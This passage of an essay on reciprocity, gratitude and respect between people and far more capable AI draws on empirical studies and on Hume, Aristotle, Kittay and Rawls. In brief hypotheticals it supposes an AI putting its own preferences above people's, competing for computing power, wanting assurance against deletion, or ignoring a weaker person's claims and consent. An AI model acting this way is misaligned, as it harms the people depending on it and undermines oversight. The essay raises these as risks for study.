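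Older research also suggests that reciprocity does not apply only to people. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found that people apply many social rules to computers, even though they know that computers are machines. In one experiment, which Nass published with B. J. Fogg in 1997, people did more work for a computer that had just helped them than for a different computer, as if they were returning a favour. Harari and Amir accept that people sometimes reciprocate with machines, but think that people do so unevenly.

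A better test would give some people a way to help the AI in return, such as correcting its mistakes, and check whether those people felt less threatened by its help. Harari and Amir similarly suggest that designers could have a system acknowledge what the user has already contributed, but they leave open whether this would work.

Help from an AI might leave people free of any sense of debt and still make them feel less competent. Asking ChatGPT for ideas doesn't take up a colleague's time, and in the studies by Watkins and his colleagues, people felt more indebted when a giver seemed to expect something back. For these reasons, one might have expected AI help to be easier to accept than a colleague's. But indebtedness and self-threat are different feelings, and Harari and Amir measured only self-threat. Ruth could be comfortable about owing her system nothing, yet feel useless when it takes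 over her accounts.

### When the AI is better at the job

*The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports the result closest to Ruth's situation. In an experiment with 199 software developers, using tasks that developers see as part of who they are, unrequested help from an AI caused more self-threat than requested help, but only when the AI was more competent than the developer.

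So it seems a much more capable system would be more threatening. Harari and two other researchers similarly found in 2022 that unrequested help from human colleagues was especially threatening when the helper had higher status.

But the developers were comparing themselves with the AI on work they presumably took pride in. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that unrequested help was more threatening when the task mattered more to people's identity. This fits Nadler's suggestion about help from people, and it means the developers' reaction may not carry over to Ruth's doses.

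Adam and colleagues compared AI systems of lower, equal and higher competence, so their study can't show whether the threat keeps growing as the gap widens. The threat might shrink once the gap is so wide that people stop comparing themselves with the machine. Few people feel diminished by a pocket calculator, although it is far better at arithmetic than they are. But a calculator only does arithmetic, while Ruth's system might leave her with very little that she does better.

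In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to imagine a programming tool, CoCreator, that would write the code for a new feature and share it with their team without letting them check it. Some imagined handing over the task themselves, and others imagined CoCreator offering to take it. They rated how much the tool reduced their confidence in their own competence, on a scale out of 7. The average was 3.45 when they handed over the task and 4.21 when CoCreator offered to take it. They were also less satisfied with the tool when it offered. With so few participants, the effect on confidence only just reached statistical significance.

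The wording may have produced some of this effect. CoCreator began its uninvited offer by saying it had noticed the person was taking longer than usual. A human colleague who opened that way would probably offend people too. A fairer comparison would use an offer that didn't mention how slow the person was.

Diebel and colleagues measured how much the users in this experiment thought they knew about AI. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable lost more confidence when the tool stepped in uninvited, perhaps because they had expected to decide when to use it. If so, people may not find AI help easier to accept once they understand the technology better. Harari and Amir mistakenly cite the experiment as evidence that unrequested help does more damage when the AI is very knowledgeable.

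Adam, Diebel and Goutier worked on all three of these studies, so the studies are not independent. Harari and Amir, a different team, got similar results, but they too asked people to imagine a single encounter at work. Ruth has lived with her system for years. She may have stopped noticing that it acts without being asked, or each new task it takes over may bother her more than the last. Harari and Amir say researchers need to follow people over time to find out whether the threat fades.

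### People who help an AI

If people find AI help harder to accept because they can't return it, they might benefit from a chance to help the AI. In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied how helping an AI affects the helper. They had 295 people talk online to a chatbot called Chati. In most groups, Chati said it was developing a messaging app and asked for help, and participants answered five questions, such as what they liked about the app they used most. Chati did not ask the 36 people in the control group for help. Everyone rated their mood, self-esteem and loneliness before and after.

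Loneliness fell by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale among people who helped and by 0.16 among those who didn't. Helping made no reliable difference overall to good mood, bad mood or self-esteem.

This benefit is small, and helping may not have caused it. The control group went straight to the final questions, so the helpers also had a longer conversation with a chatbot that expressed interest in their opinions. A control group that chatted for just as long without helping would have separated the effect of helping from the effect of the conversation. The researchers also excluded 93 people who refused to help, so the helpers in the final sample were all willing to do a chatbot a favour, while the control group probably included some people who would have refused.

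How Chati asked for help mattered too. Loneliness fell by 0.63 points when Chati explained why each answer was useful and how it would use the answer in its design, compared with 0.32 when it only thanked people. Loneliness also fell more when Chati made clear that helping was optional (0.62) than when it gave people no choice (0.32). But most of the people who refused were presumably in the groups that had a choice, so removing them may have exaggerated the benefit of choosing freely.

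Only the helpers who had not chatted with Chati before the request ended up in a reliably better mood than the control group. Some participants had first spent about five minutes chatting with it about music and films, while others had filled in a questionnaire. Chati sometimes claimed to share participants' tastes, telling a Taylor Swift fan, for instance, that it was a huge fan too. The result is surprising because earlier research had found that people get more happiness from spending money on those they feel close to, which suggests that relatedness, or feeling connected to someone, would make people enjoy helping Chati more.

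The study doesn't show that friendliness spoils the pleasure of helping. The difference in mood between helpers who had chatted and helpers who hadn't was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also took the first mood reading after the chat, when the groups already differed. If the chat had cheered people up, their mood had less room to improve afterwards. The researchers adjusted for this, but such adjustments are rarely perfect.

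When Chati gave people no choice about helping and didn't explain how their answers were useful, their mood fell further if they had chatted with it first. A friendly conversation may lead people to expect better treatment. Similarly, if Ruth's system were warm with her every day and then ignored her suggestions about the garden, she might be more hurt than if it had always been businesslike.

The researchers made up the story that Chati was developing an app. The participants' reduced loneliness depended partly on that story, and the study didn't test how people would feel if they learned that an AI had never needed their help.

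### Why people thank chatbots

Many people thank chatbots, whether or not they can owe a chatbot thanks. A question on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu about whether people should say thank you to AI drew millions of views. Yuqi Zhu and Jianxun Chu analysed 287 of the answers in *To thank AI, or not to thank, that is the question*. About 64% were in favour of thanking AI, 21% were against, and 15% were unclear or conditional.

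The most common reason people gave for thanking AI was that it would bring better results, better models or a better future for humanity. Thanking AI just in case it becomes sentient was nearly as common a reason, though some people meant it as a joke. Others thanked AI out of habit or because they thought good manners required it, and some felt they should return the favour or show it respect. Some people who opposed thanking AI were also afraid of it, and thought it unwise to be so nice to something that might take their jobs.

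Only some of these reasons involve gratitude. A man who writes "thank you" to get a better answer next time is more like someone tipping a waiter in advance. But the people who spoke of returning a favour seemed to treat the AI as a benefactor. Everyone in the sample had chosen to write publicly about the question, so the percentages can't be generalised to all Chinese AI users.

Surveys find that most users say they are polite to AI at least some of the time. In July 2025 the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked 1,807 British adults aged 16 to 75 how often they used words like "please" and "thank you" with chatbots and virtual assistants. Of those asked, 67% said always or sometimes, and 14% said never. Ipsos also found that 36% thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely, so self-interest probably explains some of the politeness.

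People give kinder reasons for being polite to AI when a survey lists reasons to choose from. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a December 2024 survey by its publisher of more than 1,000 people in the United States and Britain. Among American users who were polite to AI, 82% said they were polite because it was nice, and 18% said it was in case of an AI uprising.

Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* (2025) reports a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries. The United Arab Emirates, Mexico and India were the only countries where more than half of users said they regularly used "please" or "thank you" with AI.

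*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorted 250,000 real conversations by how users addressed the AI. It classed 81.5% as blunt, meaning short, unsoftened commands, and 5.6% as polite, a category that included saying "please" or "thank you". Another 0.4% were deferential, meaning users apologised for asking or played down their own authority.

These figures don't prove that people lie to pollsters, because the surveys count people and *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* counts conversations. A woman who thanks a chatbot once a week and otherwise gives it blunt orders can truthfully say that she is sometimes polite. Someone who sends dozens of quick commands a day counts for much more in the conversation data than in a survey. Still, thanks are probably missing from most exchanges with AI.

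People do sometimes thank AI, but this is weak evidence of what they think of it. IT Brief UK's *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues* (2026) describes a poll of 1,500 British adults in which 23% said they thanked AI tools and 27% thanked their car's navigation system. The poll was for Moonpig, which sells greetings cards and so has an interest in the subject. Also, hardly anyone believes that a satnav cares where they are going. Ruth might likewise thank her system every night for years without ever deciding whether it meant her well.

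### Deference and reliance in real conversations

The largest study of how people defer to a chatbot, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic. The team wanted to know how often a conversation could leave people with false beliefs, with judgements that didn't reflect their own values, or with actions they might regret. They also looked for conditions that might make this more likely, including treating Claude as an authority and relying on it to get through daily life.

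The researchers used AI models to detect these conditions. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the signs of each condition in the remaining conversations as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Telling Claude "you're the expert on this" was a mild sign of treating it as an authority, "you know better than me" was moderate, and declaring complete submission to its wisdom was severe. Telling Claude that one couldn't get through the day without it was a severe sign of reliance. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's messages.

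According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe deference to Claude's authority in about 1 in 3,900. Mild signs were much more common, at roughly 1 in 150 for reliance and 1 in 175 for deference.

Oddly, moderate deference was rarer than severe deference, at about 1 in 8,500 conversations. The summaries suggest this is because many of the conversations involved users calling Claude "Master", sometimes in role-play. In another large group, users made Claude call them master, the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. The labels seem to reflect a dramatic way of talking at least as much as a habit of obeying.

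More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the ratings people gave. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts as agreement when the model rates a conversation moderate and a person rates it severe. The first model also wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs.

The method is also likely to miss people who defer without saying so. Ruth, who does whatever her system decides about her medicine, might never write that she trusts it. How often people handed over decisions may be a better guide to that kind of deference. In about 1 in 113 conversations, someone regularly let Claude make important but separate decisions, which the researchers counted as a moderate level of deference. Some people asked it what to write to a romantic partner, sent the message unchanged and came back for the next one. A few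 later regretted it and felt that the message hadn't really been theirs.

Deferring to Claude isn't necessarily harmful. Sharma and colleagues point out that patients rightly treat doctors as authorities, and that losing a skill need not matter if a person can still live by her own values. They worry about people who give up judgements that ought to be their own. On this view, Ruth could leave her doses to the system, but it would be more worrying if she let it decide whether to forgive her sister.

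Reliance in the study was also milder than dependence in Ruth's sense. People who relied on Claude heavily might ask it whether to shower or eat first, and some were distressed when they reached a limit on messages. But most of those with moderate or severe signs of reliance had some support from other people, even if patchy. For about a quarter, that support had collapsed or they had rejected it. This group came closest to having no good alternative, although another chatbot could probably have replaced Claude.

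Users' ratings are a poor guide to whether this help was good for them. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower than average when people showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but people who had come to believe something false with Claude's encouragement still tended to rate the conversation well. The summary of those false-belief cases includes users telling Claude "thank you for saving the day", and they may have been sincerely grateful for help that had harmed them.

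The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe potential for harm rose over that period. They can't say whether the cause was newer models, a change in who was giving ratings, or people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot. They also can't tell whether any one person came to rely more on Claude, because they examined each conversation separately. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and ask what they did after closing the chat.

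## What people could give back

The volunteers who answered a chatbot's questions about messaging apps felt slightly less lonely afterwards, but their answers were of no real use to the chatbot. Whether Ruth could give her system anything useful depends partly on what counts as giving back.

In an equal exchange, each person gets about as much as they give, as when neighbours swap an hour of babysitting for an hour of gardening. A proportional return depends on the giver's means, so a poor patient's jar of jam may be a full return for an operation. In a communal relationship, people give because the other person needs something, and they don't track who has given more. Someone who can't repay a benefactor may pass the benefit on, as when a violinist whose teacher charged her nothing gives free lessons herself. One relationship can include several of these kinds of giving. Two brothers might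 nurse each other through an illness without counting the hours and still split a restaurant bill to the penny.

### Trading with something that is better at everything

Ruth already pays her provider a fee in return for her care. But her pension depends on people earning money, and it isn't obvious what they could sell once an AI does every job better.

Economists usually answer with the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything, because the gain depends on what each has to give up. Suppose that an AI and a person can each spend an hour on research or on care:

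| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research given up for one unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 units |
| Person | 1 unit | 1 unit | 1 unit |

In the 36 seconds the AI needs to produce a unit of care, it could produce 10 units of research instead. The person needs an hour to produce a unit of care and gives up one unit of research to do it. Suppose she supplies the care and the AI gives her 5 units of research in return. The AI ends up with 5 more units of research than if it had done the caring itself, and she has 4 more than if she had spent her hour on research. Any exchange rate between 1 and 10 units of research per unit of care leaves both better off.

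By the same figures, an hour of her work is worth little, since it saves the AI only 36 seconds. Those seconds may be valuable if there is only one AI and it is always busy, but engineers can copy software. Suppose another copy costs $20 an hour to run, including the chips and electricity. Then 36 seconds of its time cost 20 cents, and nobody has a reason to pay her more than that for an hour of the same care. If her food and housing come to $3 for each hour she works, she can't live on her wage. Anyone who had to pay for her upkeep would do better to run the copy as long as it costs less than 100 times her upkeep, or $300 an hour.

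Ricardo's argument still holds. If somebody else pays for the person's food, her hour is worth 20 cents to the AI, and trading is better than not trading. But his argument doesn't show that the wage will be enough to live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The remaining horses could still pull carts, but for most jobs their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

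The example also treats care from a person and care from an AI as the same product, which is sometimes false. If Ruth wants to see an old colleague, no number of copies of an AI can replace him. His visit is one of the "special goods" that Simon Keller thought only a particular person can give. But the visit benefits Ruth, and the AI gains from it only if it wants her to be happy. An AI that cared about her might pay for the colleague's taxi. People could keep earning money from one another this way but still have nothing to sell to an AI that was indifferent to them.

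### Hume's weaker creatures

If people had nothing to trade, kindness might be a stronger party's only reason to treat them well. David Hume described such a case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He thought the rules of justice, by which he mainly meant property rules, exist because they are useful to people who are roughly equal in strength and gain from one another's restraint.

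Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could not own anything, because we could take whatever we wanted. Our dealings with them would not be a society, which requires some equality. He thought this was plainly our situation with animals.

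In a world with caregiving AI, people would be the weaker creatures. On Hume's account, Ruth's system ought to be kind to her, but it would do her no injustice by spending her pension on something else, because the money would be hers only as long as the system let her keep it.

This reasoning is dangerous in practice because the stronger party decides whether others are too weak for justice to apply, and it benefits from deciding that they are. In his next example, Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that justice did not apply between them, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests he thought they were wrong.

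The American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive and physical disabilities, rejects the idea that justice is only for those who can cooperate as equals. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she argued that theories based on this idea leave out people who depend on others, as everyone does at some time, and those who look after them. She grounds equality in the fact that each of us is "some mother's child", someone who was once cared for as a person who mattered, whatever we could do in return. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), also denies that justice is a bargain for mutual advantage. She holds that every person's dignity entitles them to certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and hold property, and she extends a similar argument to animals. On either view, taking Ruth's pension would be unjust however little she could do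 about it.

Kittay and Nussbaum give good reasons to think that the weak have claims of justice, but not that the strong will respect those claims. Hume was partly explaining why people follow rules of justice, so he could reply that Ruth needs a carer with some motive to respect her claims. Human carers were once infants and may one day be frail, so they can see themselves in the people they look after, but an AI has no such history. Nussbaum's argument may be easier for an AI to accept than Kittay's, since it doesn't rely on having had a mother, but someone would still have to build an AI that cared about justice.

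### The weaker friend does what he can

In *On Friendship, Bk. VIII of the Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle discusses friendships between parents and children and between rulers and subjects. He thought that people who couldn't exchange equal amounts could still be friends if they gave each other different things. He thought the weaker friend should receive more help and the stronger friend more honour. The better or more useful friend should also be loved more than he loves, and Aristotle says that loving in proportion to merit is the main way unequal friends can become equals.

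Aristotle held that friendship asks people to do what they can, which may be much less than the other person deserves. Nobody could ever return the equivalent of what he has received from his parents or the gods, but someone who serves them as well as he can counts as a good man. In Aristotle's view, a son is always in debt to his father, however well he serves him, although the father can cancel the debt as any creditor can.

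The right measure of a return also depends on the kind of friendship. If two people are friends because they are useful to each other, the recipient should return what the help was worth to him, or more if he can. If they are friends because of their good character, the giver's purpose matters more. If that applied to Ruth and the caring system, she could make a full return with affection, honour and the occasional small service.

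Aristotle thought that friendship is impossible when the gap between the two sides is too great. He gives the gods as the clearest case, and adds that ordinary people don't expect to be friends with kings or with the wisest men. He admits that nobody can say exactly where the limit lies, since a friendship can survive a good deal of inequality. If a friend became a god, we would lose him, so Aristotle asks whether we really want the greatest good for our friends. He answers that we wish a friend well as the human being he is. Someone fond of her AI system might likewise have mixed feelings about its next upgrade, which could widen the gap between them.

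Aristotle isn't entirely consistent about the gods, because he later compares people's friendship with them to children's friendship with their parents. Perhaps he meant that people can love and honour the gods without the more equal kind of friendship, in which each gives and gets much the same. Ruth could love and honour a system in that way however capable it was, provided it was good to her.

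Differences in character matter as well as differences in ability. Aristotle says that a good man doesn't become friends with someone of higher rank unless that person also has a better character. So a brilliant AI with an ordinary character would be a poor friend, though one that was far better than Ruth in both ability and character might be too distant.

He also says that there can be no friendship with a tool, an ox or a slave "qua slave", because the two sides have nothing in common. But Aristotle allows friendship with a slave as a human being, because a human being can share in a system of law or make an agreement. The chatbot is probably closest to the tool. The caring system could presumably make an agreement with Ruth and keep it, so being artificial wouldn't rule it out as a friend. But she couldn't be its friend merely as its owner, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI to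 be both a loyal servant and a companion.

### Gifts to gods who need nothing

The gap between gods and humans was the largest Aristotle could think of, but Greek worshippers still gave the gods presents and hoped for favours. In the *Iliad*, the priest Chryses asks Apollo to punish the Greek army and reminds the god of the temple he roofed and the fat thigh bones he burned for him. In the 1998 study *Pleasing thighs*, Parker wrote that scholars had undervalued reciprocity in Greek religion. People in Greek literature sometimes felt that a god had let them down when their prayers failed, which suggests they thought their gifts gave them some claim on the god, even though they couldn't enforce it.

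*The Gift of Sacrifice* describes how a sacrifice acknowledged that people ranked below the gods, and how this allowed them to ask for favours. Hobbes's cheerful recipients also give their superiors acknowledgement in return for what they receive. Jim (2012) distinguishes thank-offerings, which people made after a god had helped them, from offerings made before an undertaking and offerings meant to appease the gods or the dead. Survey respondents who said they were polite to AI in case of an uprising were making something like an offering of appeasement.

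Plato's *Euthyphro*, which Project Gutenberg publishes in English, questions whether people can give the gods anything in return. Socrates asks Euthyphro, who claims to be an expert on religion, what piety is. Euthyphro suggests that it means looking after the gods. Socrates points out that looking after horses makes them better, and Euthyphro agrees that nobody improves a god. Euthyphro then compares piety to the service that servants give their masters. Socrates replies that a shipbuilder's servants help build ships, and asks what the gods produce with people's help. Euthyphro can't name anything definite.

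Euthyphro falls back on prayer and sacrifice, which Socrates sums up as gods and men "doing business with one another". Socrates points out that if the gods give us every good thing and get nothing in return, we have much the better side of the deal. Euthyphro replies that they get honour, and that our gifts please them. Socrates objects that this returns to a definition he has already rejected, that piety is whatever the gods love.

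His objection counts against Euthyphro's definition, but it doesn't show that pleasing someone is worthless. If the caring system enjoys hearing that Ruth slept well, she gives it something of value by telling it. The unfeeling system gets nothing from being honoured, however sincere she is.

The question about the shipbuilder's servants suggests a more useful return, which is to help with the work. Ruth can't calculate a dose, but she can report that a new drug makes her dizzy when she stands up, which no blood test would show. If the system uses her report to treat other patients, she has helped it do what it is trying to do. This works with the unfeeling system too, because it still has aims. But she can help this way only while the system needs to be told, and one day it might detect her dizziness from the way she walks.

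### Giving because someone needs it

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills argued in 1979 that people follow different rules for giving in different relationships. In an exchange relationship, they give in return for what they have received or expect to receive, while in a communal relationship they give because the other person needs something or would enjoy it. In one of their experiments, unmarried male students helped an attractive woman with a task, and she then either repaid them or did not. Repayment made the men like her more if they thought she was married, but less if they thought she was single and so may have hoped for a closer relationship.

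Ruth's arrangement mixes the two. She has an exchange relationship with the provider, but the system attends to her needs without keeping track of what each has given. Earp and colleagues, who include Clark, treat care and transaction as separate functions that a relationship can serve. In their example, a lonely person confides in a chatbot, which says it can't discuss personal matters and suggests looking elsewhere for help. That reply would be reasonable from a maths tutor but badly wrong from a mental health app.

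A communal relationship can be very one-sided. Parents do far more for a baby than the baby does for them, and few people think this is unfair to the parents. So it needn't matter that Ruth could rarely help her system, as long as she would respond if it needed her.

The AI might never need Ruth, however. To need something in the relevant sense is to be worse off without it, and a system without welfare can't be worse off. It uses electricity, but a car uses petrol, and filling the tank isn't a kindness to the car. If nothing can be good or bad for the AI, Ruth can't have a two-way communal relationship with it.

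Some philosophers would disagree, because they think a life goes well when one gets what one wants, whether or not one feels anything. On that view, the unfeeling system might have some welfare, because it has lasting aims. If its main aim is to keep Ruth healthy, the best thing she can do for it is to take her pills and recover. This resembles Seneca's idea that receiving a gift gladly is already a way of giving something back.

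The caring system might have needs of its own, such as some rest from night-time calls or an assurance that nobody will delete it when a newer model comes out. Ruth can't give it either of these, but its provider could, and a government could require the provider to do so. People's obligations to the system may therefore be mostly collective.

Most discussion of AI alignment concerns how to give AI systems goals that suit people. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that humanity also has a collective duty to align itself with the needs of AI. He sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines, and he wants alignment to help machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them. He thinks these echoes should change our approach even if machines can never truly think like people.

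That addition needs more support. Degroot's comparison is fair if things can go well or badly for a machine, which is possible even if it thinks very differently from people. If they can't, using it for work isn't exploitation, and the reasons for treating it well would have to come from the effects on people. People are the stronger party for now, and Hume's example of the Europeans in America supports part of Degroot's case by showing how easily a stronger party persuades itself that the weaker one has no claims.

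Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, takes nearly the opposite position in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He points out that an AI can talk and act as if it had an inner life without having one. If developers train a system to suspect that it has moral status, it might put its own preferences above people's and compete with them for computing power. He also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill's prediction that soon after people create the first artificial beings whose interests matter morally, there will be enormous numbers of them, whose combined interests will outweigh those of everyone on Earth. Suleyman thinks this should be unacceptable to anyone who cares about humanity's future.

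MacAskill's prediction is a problem for giving according to need. If a billion copies of Ruth's system each needed something, treating every need equally would leave very little for her. But people don't usually apply communal norms so impartially. Parents, for example, feed their own children before anyone else's. A conclusion can also be true even if we find it unacceptable. If Suleyman is right about the danger, that is a strong reason not to create such beings in large numbers, but any that already existed would still have needs.

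### What an AI could thank people for

Ruth's system might also have reasons to be grateful to people, most obviously for its existence. Aristotle says that a father is responsible for his children's existence, which people consider the greatest good. But on a common view, benefiting someone means making him better off than he was, and before he was created there was nobody to make better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that children then couldn't owe gratitude for being born, since parents can't intend an impossible benefit. Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that causing someone to exist can be good for him even if not existing would not have been worse for him. That seems right about a happy life, since it would be strange if someone who was glad to be alive had to deny that his life was good for him.

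Even if Parfit is right, how much thanks people deserve for making the system would depend on why they made it. Couples sometimes have a baby partly in the hope that it can donate bone marrow to a sick sibling, and they may also love the baby for its own sake. A company that built a caring system only because it would sell deserves less thanks. Philosophers who deny that creation is a benefit, such as Terrance McConnell, still think children can owe gratitude for what their parents do for them afterwards. The system might likewise be grateful to an engineer who spent months correcting a fault that distressed it.

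Human knowledge is a more promising gift. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, on Overcoming Bias, that advanced AI systems are our descendants in a Darwinian sense because they inherit almost all the human culture they can. He thinks evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and to be wary of rivals living alongside them, so we should indulge AI. One reply on his page is that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, and rarely about descendants as such.

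Hanson's argument is about our attitude to AI, and inheriting something isn't enough to make gratitude appropriate. Most of the people whose writing has trained AI systems never meant to help one, and some have sued to stop their work being used. If gratitude is appropriate only toward someone who meant to benefit you, an AI system could appreciate having these people's work but not be grateful to them. Gratitude would make more sense toward someone who wrote an encyclopedia article for anybody who might want to learn, although she was probably picturing human readers.

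Gratitude also involves some duties about how to use a gift. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person accepts a rare edition of Kant and immediately throws it away. The philosopher Paul Camenisch argued that recipients shouldn't treat a gift in ways that would obviously disgust the giver or defeat her reasonable hopes for it. If a doctor published her research so that others could treat kidney disease, a system that learned from her work and used it to murder people with poison would also be showing ingratitude to her.

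People could protect AI systems, for example by passing laws against deleting or tormenting any that have experiences. This is easiest while people are still stronger, so an AI that later surpassed them might have good reason to be grateful. Such laws would deserve less gratitude if people passed them only to secure good treatment for themselves later.

People could also give the AI their trust. Claudia Card thought that a benefactor's confidence in a recipient was itself valuable, and an AI might be glad that people had let it make decisions when they could have refused. But trust is a gift only if the person giving it is able to withhold it. Ruth's trust isn't much of a gift, because she would become seriously ill without the system. Her doctors didn't exactly give it their trust either, since they stopped checking its decisions because they could no longer follow its reasons.

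None of these gifts requires the AI to need people's help. You can be grateful to a friend for doing something you could easily have done yourself, and Tony Manela uses cases like this to argue that gratitude doesn't always include a sense of dependence. A caring system might be touched if Ruth's grandson dusted its sensors, even though it could have sent a machine to do it.

Gratitude in an AI could matter a great deal to people, because grateful people are especially reluctant to harm their benefactors. The encyclopedia gives the example of a successful businessman who is about to ruin a rival through honest competition when he discovers that she once made a great sacrifice to help him. Beating her would not be wrong, but if he is grateful he will go out of his way to spare her, perhaps by not selling in her region. A grateful AI might similarly leave people some land or energy that it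 could have used for something else.

Developers would be tempted to train this gratitude into AI systems directly. Trained gratitude could be as real as trained care, but it matters whether the system has anything to be grateful for. A company that made a system with experiences, worked it without rest and taught it to feel thankful for its existence would have produced the servility that Card warned about. If the system later came to see its gratitude as a trick, people could lose the protection they were counting on.

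### Passing the benefit on

In 2022 the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe argued that designers should stop trying to build reciprocity between people and social robots, which some had tried in order to make robots easier to accept. In tests of Hobbit, a care robot for older people, participants and the robot helped each other, and participants afterwards believed that the support had been mutual. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners have wanted to do something nice for them in return for the cleaning. Van Wynsberghe regards this apparent reciprocity as deception, because the robots only respond to commands and don't return kindness or deserve it.

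Maartje de Graaf had written that there should be no problem if users feel well served and are satisfied with how the robot behaves. She argued that people also play roles with one another, so it is hard to separate appearance from reality in social life. Van Wynsberghe replied that the faults of human relationships don't justify designing the same faults into machines. She is right about present robots, and users' satisfaction is weak evidence that nobody has misled them. But her argument depends on the robot having nothing to gain from kindness, so it wouldn't apply to a caring system that honestly told Ruth what it needed.

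Van Wynsberghe also fears that robots will take money and attention away from human carers, and that objection would still apply. Care ethicists such as Joan Tronto think a just society gives something back to its carers, for instance by making sure the work doesn't leave them poor. A hospital that buys robots may hire and train fewer nurses, and staff who feel that a delivery robot deserves a break have one more thing to look after. Van Wynsberghe would prefer machines that help people care for their carers, such as a powered suit that reduces the strain on a nurse lifting a patient.

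Kittay proposed something similar for human carers. She called her principle *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The mother needn't repay the doula, just as the baby doesn't repay its mother. Each receives care from someone who can give it, and society has to make sure that carers have support. Ruth could take part by paying taxes that fund human nurses, or by spending the mornings her system has freed for her with a neighbour who has nobody to help him.

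People can pass the benefit on even if the AI needs nothing, and the AI's greater capability doesn't make this harder. Whether doing so counts as giving something back depends on what the giver wants. If Ruth's caring system wants her neighbour to do well, Ruth is helping with something it cares about when she visits him. If volunteers released the system in the hope that people would look after one another better, she is doing what they hoped for. If a firm built it only for profit, her visits repay nobody, though the neighbour may enjoy them just as much. Even if he had an equally good system to manage his medicine and bills, he might still want somebody to have lunch with.

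## Whether respect survives a large gap in ability

Ruth's neighbour can enjoy her company without caring that a machine manages her medicine and money. But the machine knows how much better it is at managing both than she is, and it might therefore conclude that it needn't consult her.

### Standing and esteem

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect from appraisal respect in 1977. A surgeon shows recognition respect for a patient's standing as a person when she asks for his consent before operating. She would still have to ask even if she had no appraisal respect for him because she thought he was a coward and a cheat.

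This distinction explains how everyone can deserve equal respect even though some people are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) points out that we can't owe everyone equal esteem, since people don't all behave equally well. We can still owe everyone equal recognition.

A gap in ability is directly relevant only to appraisal respect, and perhaps only to part of it, because Darwall mainly meant esteem for character. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses a tennis player who breaks the sport's code of conduct. She can lose other players' esteem however good her backhand is. Similarly, a system that outdid Ruth at every task might still esteem her for going through with an operation that frightened her, since a system with nothing to fear could never show that kind of courage.

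Recognition respect looks safer because nobody has to earn it, but it takes more than doing what someone wants. The encyclopedia's example is a teenager who looks down on adults but is polite to a friend's parents as part of a scheme to get the car. LeCun's hardwired machine wouldn't be scheming, but it wouldn't respect Ruth either, because it would obey her without taking any view of her standing. On the human side, fear isn't enough. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a watchful, slightly fearful respect that a new sailor needs for the sea, and people could have that for a superior AI even if it treated them as vermin.

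Darwall's definition requires the system to give Ruth's standing its proper weight, but it doesn't settle how much weight is proper. A system far more capable than she is might decide that her standing deserves very little.

### Equal status and graded status

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defended equal status using what he called a range property. Being inside a circle is one example, since a point near the edge is as much inside the circle as the centre is. Rawls thought moral personality was another. People have it if they can form a plan for their own lives and have a sense of justice, at least to some minimum degree. Anyone who meets the minimum has a claim to equal justice, and having more of these capacities doesn't strengthen the claim. If Ruth and her system both meet the minimum, they are equals, however far the system exceeds it.

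Allen Buchanan defended a similar view in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), which considers people enhanced by drugs or genetic engineering. On his view, a vastly better memory would make someone better at many things without making her more of a person. He doubted that anyone had described a capacity that would give its owner a higher moral status. He was more worried that, in practice, enhanced people would treat everyone else as inferior.

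Jeff McMahan found it harder to rule out a moral status higher than that of people. Most people believe that a human being has a higher status than a dog, and they usually explain this by human capacities such as self-awareness and reasoning. *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) considers beings whose capacities exceed ours by a similar margin. If one jump in capacity raised people above dogs, another might raise these beings above people. It might then be permissible to sacrifice a person for one of them in circumstances where it would be wrong to sacrifice one person for another.

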